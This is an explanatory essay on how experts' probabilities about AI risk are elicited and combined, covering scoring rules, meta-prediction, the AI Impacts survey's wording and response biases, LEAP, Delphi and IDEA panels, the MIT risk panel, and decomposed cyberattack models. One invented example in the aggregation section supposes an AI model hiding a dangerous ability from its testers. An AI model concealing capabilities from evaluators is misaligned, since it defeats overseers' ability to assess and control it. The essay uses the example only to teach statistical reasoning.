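# Expert elicitation for contested questions about AI risk, including meta-prediction

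## What is expert elicitation, and why is AI risk a hard case for it?

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about an uncertain question, usually as probabilities, and combining them. Analysts use it when data are missing. An engineer can work out how often a common type of pump fails from maintenance records, but nobody has records of how often a nuclear waste store leaks over ten thousand years, so analysts ask people who have studied the rock and the containers. Unlike in an informal consultation, organisers fix the wording of the question, choose the panel, ask for numbers (people interpret words like "likely" very differently) and settle on a way of combining the answers.

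Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND, an American research institute. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, with feedback in between. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits their 1963 paper with the core principles of structured elicitation. Nuclear engineers came to elicitation separately, through risk modelling. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by splitting it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining these in a logical diagram. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the study as the first large-scale use of this approach on a complex engineered system. Such a diagram needs a number at every branch, and where the records don't provide one, someone has to use their judgement.

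Researchers now ask experts such questions about AI. These range from narrow questions, such as how much a model with a given test score would help an attacker with one step of a cyberattack, to broad ones, such as how likely AI is to end human civilisation. Jackson and colleagues see the growing reliance on elicitation partly as a way to make up for weak measurement, since a benchmark can show that a model has a capability but not how likely it is that anyone will be harmed.

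Experts' answers to the broadest questions are very far apart. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers about the probability of extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human power. Richard Hanania reports that the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their answers were 1%, 10% and 25%. He asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers, which is roughly the problem that more elaborate elicitation methods try to solve.

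### Probability as a degree of belief

A researcher who answers "10%" is giving a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the figures in the same survey are estimates of an unprecedented risk and are not based on any measured frequency.

A lottery gives the idea a definite meaning. Offer the researcher a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100. If she has no preference when ten of the balls are red, her probability for the event is 10%. (When the event is human extinction the prize is worthless, a problem that comes back in a worse form once anyone tries to score the forecast.)

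An expert's probability can be subjective without being arbitrary. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bayesian statistics treats such a probability as a "degree of belief" that new evidence can shift. The belief is called the prior before the evidence and the posterior after it. For example, how far a new test result for an AI model should move an expert's estimate depends on how much more likely that result is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

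Subjective probabilities can also be judged as a set. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the things to which she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for her other percentages. Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast, and it isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Touzet and colleagues list calibration training among the best practices for elicitation, along with formal protocols and diverse panels. But such training relies on questions with known answers, and doing well at forecasting next year's benchmark scores is rather weak evidence that an expert's probabilities for 2100 are reliable.

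### Own answers and meta-predictions

Researchers can ask an expert what she herself believes about a question. They can also ask her to predict how other respondents will answer it, which is called a meta-prediction.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (the wording appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). This question asks for the respondent's own estimate. A meta-prediction question would ask her to predict the median answer of the other respondents. She could answer 2% to the first question and 5% to the second without contradicting herself, if she thinks her colleagues are more worried than she is. The organisers can check the 5% as soon as the replies are in, but they may never be able to check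 the 2%.

Even specialists can easily confuse the two. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One of its questions asked what share of the panellists would say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average prediction was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of that scenario, then restored the original wording after criticism, both in its report and in the announcement, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist who feels certain that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid in 2030.

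### Scoring a forecast

Experts may adjust the estimates they report to look sensible or bold, or to alarm the public. The standard remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

The best-known rule for scoring probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

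To see why honesty pays, suppose that a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. She expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the last term, and (q − p)² is zero when she reports exactly what she believes and grows as her report moves away from that in either direction. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 0.7 would minimize her expected penalty by reporting 1.

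Scoring a forecast requires a known outcome. Many of the central questions about AI risk are unresolvable, meaning that nobody will learn the true answer in time to score the forecasters, or ever. A penalty due in 2100 gives hardly anyone a reason to be careful today. Extinction poses a worse problem, because nobody would survive to do the scoring. A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is p and reports q is penalized only if extinction doesn't happen, so her expected penalty is (1 − p)q². This is smallest at q = 0, whatever p is, so she gets her best expected Brier score by reporting no risk, even if she thinks extinction is likely.

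The table gives the expected penalty for someone who believes that the probability is 0.7.

| Reported probability | Brier score | Plain distance | Brier score, when nobody survives the event to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.147 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.243 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the probabilities are small, waiting for the outcome would tell us little about which expert had the better estimate. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the catastrophe does not happen. Their squared-error penalties are 0.0001 and 0.01. Both are close to zero, and a single non-event is weak evidence for choosing between them.

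### Where AI differs from reactors and floods

Flood modellers can compare their predictions with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers of catastrophic AI risk have no such check, because the events have not occurred and records of near misses are poor. They cannot show that a model is right without observing the outcomes they hope to prevent. Nuclear engineers can also specify and bound the ways a plant might fail, which is much harder to do for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended settings.

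The lack of cases affects the experts as well as the people checking them. Participants in the workshop behind that paper thought that experts struggle to make informed judgements without data, and that few people know both AI and the relevant field of harm. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, calling a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while adding that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Some experts won't give a number, and a questionnaire that accepts only percentages can't record their answer. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, one group replied that too little is known for any estimate.

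Another difficulty is that surveys define catastrophe differently. In a recent LEAP survey, an event counted as a catastrophe only if it killed more than one in ten of the world's people within five years, which is over 800 million at today's population, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A panel study from MIT set the bar at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The same expert could give a high probability under the MIT definition and a tiny one under LEAP's without contradicting themselves.

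Careful wording helps with this only up to a point. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already exists, and 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. If researchers given a definition can't agree on whether such a system exists, a forecast of when it will arrive may be impossible to resolve even after the forecast date has passed.

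Many of the best-informed people also have a stake in the answer. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of a group of current and former AI company employees who gave interviews about the dangers, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. It is not obvious which way working for a lab would bias someone. An employee might play the danger down to protect the product, or play it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful. People who work on safety have careers that depend on the risk being real.

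The makeup of the sample can also bias the result in either direction. The interview series with Phuong over-represents safety staff, according to its makers, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists about the field's potential.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that it isn't based on an observed frequency. It could still be an honest degree of belief from someone who has thought about the problem for years, but we have no way to tell how well calibrated he is on a question like this.

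### When many experts amount to one

*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Hinton made his remark about 10% in the same week. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes further support, including from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. That makes four experts, but how much evidence their agreement provides depends on whether they reached their views from separate observations or from the same arguments and incidents, which a count doesn't show.

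An invented example makes the distinction exact. Experts estimate the probability that an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability from its testers. Before any testing, everyone puts it at 50%. A test for the ability comes back positive 80% of the time if the model is hiding it, and 20% of the time if it isn't. A test result is a signal, meaning a piece of evidence about the true answer that a respondent has seen. An expert who sees one positive result moves from 50% to 80%, because a positive result is four times as likely if the model is hiding the ability.

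Now suppose that two experts both say 80%, so the average of their answers is also 80%. If both read the same report of a single test, they hold shared information, and 80% is the right conclusion. If each ran her own test, each holds private information, which only one or a few respondents have. Each result multiplies the odds by four, so together they bring the odds to 16 to 1, and the right conclusion is about 94%.

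Averaging can also go wrong by counting shared information too often. Suppose three experts have read the same report of a positive test, and each has privately run another test that came back negative. The two results cancel out for each expert, so all three say 50%, and the average is 50%. But the full evidence is one positive result and three negatives, which gives about 6%. Averaging counts the shared report three times and each private test only once.

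These calculations rest on two assumptions. One is that respondents share a common prior, meaning they would hold the same probabilities if they had seen the same evidence. In the example, everyone starts at 50%. If one expert had started at 5%, a positive test would have raised her probability to only about 17%, and her disagreement with a colleague at 80% would have come from their different priors rather than from different evidence.

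The other assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is known, one respondent's signal gives no further information about another's. The two test results may well agree, since both track the truth. But given that the model hides the ability, a positive result on the first test must not make a positive result on the second more likely. Two teams that built their tests from the same faulty set of prompts would violate this assumption, because their tests would tend to fail together.

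If two experts both answer 80%, the organiser can't tell from those answers alone whether they ran separate tests or read the same report. Their meta-predictions differ between the two cases, though. An expert who ran her own test doesn't know her colleague's result. Because her own was positive, she thinks there is a 68% chance that her colleague's was too, so she expects her colleague's answer to be about 61% on average. An expert who knows that they both read the same report expects her colleague to answer 80%.

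## How do surveys ask AI researchers about risk, and how far does the wording decide the answer?

The best-known figures on how AI researchers rate the risk of extinction come from surveys that ask respondents only for their own estimates. AI Impacts has run four of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. In that round, the median probability of extinction or a comparable loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Portfolio reports a mean of about 18%, which is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

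A shift in relatively few answers may have been enough to double the median in fourteen months. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the 2023 results that the share was already between 38% and 51% that year, depending on the question.

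### Who gets the questions, and which ones

AI Impacts selects experts by where they have published, not by reputation. For the 2024 round, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). About 10% replied, or 2,052 people, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 respondents from the same six venues. Earlier rounds used only NeurIPS and ICML.

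AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the procedure for the 2023 survey, and the other rounds used a closely similar one. The invitation describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk. AI Impacts announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays respondents, usually $50. Before launch, it asks test respondents to talk through what they think each question means.

At each step, the survey software randomly picks a question, or a version of one, to show each respondent, so most questions reach only 5% to 50% of respondents. This lets AI Impacts ask about more things and test how wording affects the answers. The groups who see different versions differ only by chance, so if their answers are far apart, the wording is the likely reason.

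The main risk question has three versions, which differ in the cause and the deadline. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and use the same wording for the outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version | Cause | Deadline | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 5% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% |
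| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% |

These medians are inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so the loss-of-control version can't be more likely than the general one. Yet the researchers who saw the loss-of-control version gave a median twice as high. No individual contradicted herself, because each saw only one version. The likely explanation, familiar in psychology, is that people often find an event more probable when the description includes a way for it to happen.

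AI Impacts concludes from the three versions only that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. That seems right to me as far as wording goes, since no version produced a lower median.

The survey also separately asks every respondent how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, with "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst possibility. Answers to this question produced the 38% at the bottom of the 2023 range. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of respondents who expected more harm than good overall still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

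None of these questions measures the risk of literal extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability reflects extinction rather than disempowerment or other disasters, and some respondents wrote in about other risks. A headline that reports the median as the "chance of extinction" therefore overstates what researchers said.

### Every task or every occupation

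Wording has its largest effect on forecast dates. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 round, researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098.

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. The predicted date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the one for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes part of the difference to economic deployment, which takes longer than developing the capability. But Portfolio describes the question as being about when automation becomes possible, whether or not employers have adopted it. AI Impacts says the reason for such a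 large gap is unclear, and that the definitions and the way it asks may both contribute. Perhaps people think of writing code when asked about "tasks" and of nurses and plumbers when asked about "occupations".

| Round | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2024 the date for tasks moved 19 years closer, from 2061 to 2042. Switching from tasks to occupations moves it almost three times as far. The dates themselves therefore deserve little trust, but the trend deserves more, because AI Impacts has kept its wording nearly constant and both dates have moved in the same direction. (The biggest jump, between 2022 and 2023, coincided with the expansion from two venues to six, so part of it could come from a change in who answered.)

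### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats. The fixed-years format asks for the probability that machines will reach a milestone within given periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The fixed-probabilities format asks when that probability will reach given levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout.

Either way, each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. Analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

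The choice of curve can matter a great deal when people think an event is remote. Suppose a respondent gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50. A curve with the same chance every year comes within two percentage points of all her answers and reaches 50% after about 155 years. A log-logistic curve, in which the yearly chance eventually falls, fits slightly better and reaches 50% after about 209 years. Her answers don't cover the later years, where the two curves diverge. A 50% date as distant as 2098 may likewise depend heavily on the choice of curve if many respondents' answers stop well short of that date.

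### Percentages or odds

Percentages are an awkward way to express tiny risks. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%, and might write 1% instead if they aren't used to such numbers.

AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) at the Forecasting Research Institute. They showed one group of people from the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to the ordinary question. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

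The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the odds format or the examples had more effect on the answers. The lightning figure gives people a sense of what small probabilities look like, but it may also lead them to class extinction with freak accidents, so the low answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents mean one in a million when they write 5%. Someone with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny probabilities too. This is a fairly good reply. AI Impacts also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines give probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. This is less convincing, because people who consider a risk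 negligible rarely spend much time on it. AI Impacts knows of no replication of the experiment. A future round could easily test whether AI researchers respond as the public did by giving a random half of them the odds version.

### Asking about extinction by name

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents critics' objections to how the survey framed its extinction question. It also discusses effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly emphasized AI as an existential threat, and the complaint that such speculation distracts from harms like discrimination and loss of privacy.

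AI Impacts replies that half of its respondents see questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentions extinction. Its respondents also don't seem fixated on extinction. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

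When O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can take a one-in-ten chance of disaster seriously and still mention misinformation first. The share of researchers counted as worried about extinction therefore depends on whether the organisers ask for a probability, a level of concern or the first thing that comes to mind.

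### A standing panel with a narrower question

AI Impacts invites a fresh list of published authors to each round of its survey. For its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people whose forecasts ranked among the most accurate in a large past tournament) and members of the public. A standing panel makes it easier to track how the same people change their minds, but its results depend more on the organisers' judgement of who counts as an expert.

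LEAP also asks many questions that the institute can check within a few years. In spring 2026 it asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length, in human working time, of the software tasks AI models can complete. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open, so people who answered in the last days could use evidence that earlier respondents didn't have.

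*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. So even someone who knew which expert to trust would still face much of the uncertainty.

LEAP's figures for catastrophe are far below those of AI Impacts. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance of happening by 2050. The 2% isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 10%, because the surveys differ in their definitions, deadlines and respondents, so the gap doesn't show that LEAP's panel is five times less worried. LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of the world's people. That would include an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people, after which civilisation recovered,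 but AI Impacts wouldn't count it. AI Impacts would, however, count a permanent transfer of power to machines in which nobody died, which falls outside LEAP's definition. The published medians aren't enough to work out how much each difference contributes to the gap.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT panel study, set a much lower bar. Experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual.

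### The people who don't answer

Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings can reveal how wording affects answers, but not how the people who ignored the invitation would have answered. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that the 2023 round's 15% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias. Researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently from those who did.

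AI Impacts answers that such a rate is normal for a large survey of specialists. Hamilton (2003) found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but an expected rate of around 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that the survey's response rate isn't unusually low, but not that the people who replied are representative.

The evidence about what people did after opening the survey is more useful. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so sceptics didn't quit in large numbers when extinction came up. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

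AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. To check whether they explain the result, it looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which is good evidence that the 2023 figure was not produced by a group of people already very worried about AI.

The evidence is weaker for researchers who consider these surveys worthless, since they may never reply, however neutral the invitation. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from research like this.

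If researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% of respondents who gave such answers in 2024 would represent only about 34% of the researchers invited, and the true median would be below 10%. A twofold difference is larger than those AI Impacts reports between demographic groups. Women, for example, replied at about 66% of the overall rate in 2023. The exact median is therefore sensitive to who replies, but only a very strong response bias could make researchers who see a substantial risk a tiny minority.

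AI Impacts thinks that its 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues used to decide whom to invite. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at those companies. Including more company staff might therefore bring the forecast dates closer. It is less clear whether it would also raise the risk estimates, because when AI Impacts compared respondents in industry and academia in 2023, both groups gave a median of at least 5%.

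## What does a Delphi panel add to a survey?

AI Impacts collects each researcher's answers once, without showing her anyone else's. If she misread a question, or didn't know about a test a colleague had run, her answer stays as it was. A Delphi panel lets experts fix such mistakes by revising their answers after reading their colleagues' reasons.

### How the rounds work

A Delphi study usually begins with a briefing on the problem, the available evidence and the exact quantities to estimate. In the first round, each expert makes her estimates alone and writes down her reasons. This keeps the experts from making only slight adjustments to whatever number the first speaker gives.

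A facilitator sends the panel a summary of how the estimates are spread, along with the arguments for the unusual ones. The facilitator leaves out the names, so a famous professor's view carries no extra weight. Experts then keep or change their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds end. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

The written reasons matter more than the numbers. In the earlier example, three experts all said 50%, although their shared positive test and three private negative ones together implied about 6%. If the facilitator sends back only the numbers, each expert sees that two colleagues also said 50% and may take this as confirmation. If the experts also write down what they found, they all learn about the four tests and can move to about 6%.

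### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi that includes a live discussion. Experts first study the question and record a private estimate. They then discuss their differences and make a second private estimate. The organisers combine these final estimates with a formula, so the group doesn't have to negotiate a single number, a process that would favour whoever argues longest.

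For each quantity, the protocol asks an expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, her best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Asking for the bounds first discourages her from settling on a best guess and then adding a little on either side. She chooses her own confidence level because people who are told to give a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this format in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to reduce these systematic errors.

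Suppose an expert's best guess for the chance that an attack succeeds is 40%, and she is 80% confident that the chance is between 25% and 60%. Analysts can fit a curve that peaks at 40% and has 80% of its area between those bounds. If she were only 50% confident in the same bounds, the curve would have to be much wider. The analysts couldn't tell which curve to fit without asking how confident she is.

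### Agreement is easier to produce than accuracy

Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 40%. After seeing the results, each moves halfway towards the median of 10%, so their answers become 5.5%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The range has halved, but the median is still 10%, and nobody has learned anything about the risk itself. Experts who move because they don't want to stand out produce the same pattern as experts who find each other's arguments persuasive.

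Researchers can test whether Delphi improves accuracy only on questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright reviewed such experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. This is decent evidence that feedback helps. But many of the experiments gave students general-knowledge questions, where someone in the group may well know the answer and share it. Nobody on an AI risk panel knows whether a catastrophe will happen by 2030, so panelists can only share arguments and evidence. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured group methods.

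### The MIT panel

The largest Delphi study of AI risk so far comes from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries, collected in three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The experts rated 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals, under two scenarios for the following five years. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risk. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risk. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

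For each risk and scenario, an expert divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm. Someone who put 10 points on the top level was giving a 10% chance of catastrophe. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. Two of them look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
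| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The financial column leaves a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a $50 billion loss fits neither. The researchers originally set the catastrophic level at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

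Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 remained at 5% or more. The table shows how much the experts expected mitigations to reduce some of the more serious risks.

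| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are averages, and the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe. An average of 20% could mean that everyone said 20%, or that four-fifths of the panel said 5% and the rest said 80%. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average depends on which experts took part. It doesn't account for the possibility that the whole panel is wrong in the same direction.

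Between 34 and 163 of the 272 experts rated each risk, because they rated only the risks they said they knew about. Environmental harm, one of the five risks still above 10% with mitigations, had the fewest raters. Some of the 272 volunteered through a public form, and the researchers accept that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

The panel never estimated the overall chance of a catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from the separate averages for the 18 risks. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the risks this way, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For instance, an AI-assisted bioweapon could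 count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". In the extreme case where every catastrophe fell under dangerous capabilities as well as its own category, the overall chance would be only 21.5%.

### How far did the experts move?

The main benefit of a Delphi study over a survey should appear in how answers differ between the first round and the last. The headline figures don't show this difference because they give only one average for each risk and scenario. A comparison between rounds would have to start with the data the researchers have put online.

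Even then, small changes in the estimates would be hard to interpret. The survey software filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds to save time, so an expert who did nothing kept her old estimate. She might have read the other arguments and found them unconvincing, or clicked through without reading them.

The researchers set a formal test of agreement for two other sets of questions, about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The test required, among other things, that at least 90% of answers fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts' answers often met it when the ratings were near the top or bottom of the scale, for example when they rated AI users as highly vulnerable. The researchers did not apply this test to the probabilities of catastrophe, so it would be wrong to call the 21.5% a consensus.

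### Why LEAP's figure is so much lower

LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, while the MIT panel put the chance of one from dangerous capabilities alone at more than 70 times that. Most of the difference could come from the definitions. LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths, while MIT's is about 1 million, and an event can also meet the MIT definition without killing anyone.

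A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. If experts added up losses over the five years, AI-enabled fraud costing $20 billion a year would reach that amount.

Both figures could be right if at most about one in 70 catastrophes that meet the MIT definition would also meet LEAP's. That is plausible, because many kinds of events could cause $100 billion in losses without killing hundreds of millions of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about forecasting tournaments that used the 800 million threshold and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

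The definitions may not explain everything, though. The MIT researchers chose specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and they note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. To separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of who was on the panel, someone would have to ask one panel about both thresholds.

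### Splitting a cyberattack into parts

The MIT panel had to judge each risk as a whole. If an expert says 20% for "weapons and cyberattacks", readers can't tell whether she is thinking of more attackers, better attacks or more damage per attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to ask about such factors separately. They define a specific scenario, split it into measurable parts, and use IDEA to get estimates where data are scarce.

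For cyberattacks, the calculation is

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack.

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the damage would rise to about $202 million, roughly five times as much. Small disagreements about each factor can therefore produce a large disagreement about the total.

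An attack succeeds only if every required step succeeds, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. The modellers ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, and multiply the answers. If five steps each have an 80% chance, the attack has a 33% chance of success. Raising each step to 90% brings this to 59%.

Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind, and a human panel worked on one of them. It covers moderately skilled criminals who break into small businesses through software exposed to the internet, encrypt their data and threaten to publish it. The modellers first estimated the risk without useful AI, drawing mainly on crime statistics, case studies and industry reports. They then asked the experts how each part of the risk would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve cybersecurity tasks of a given difficulty.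 The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking competition problems) and BountyBench (real software vulnerabilities).

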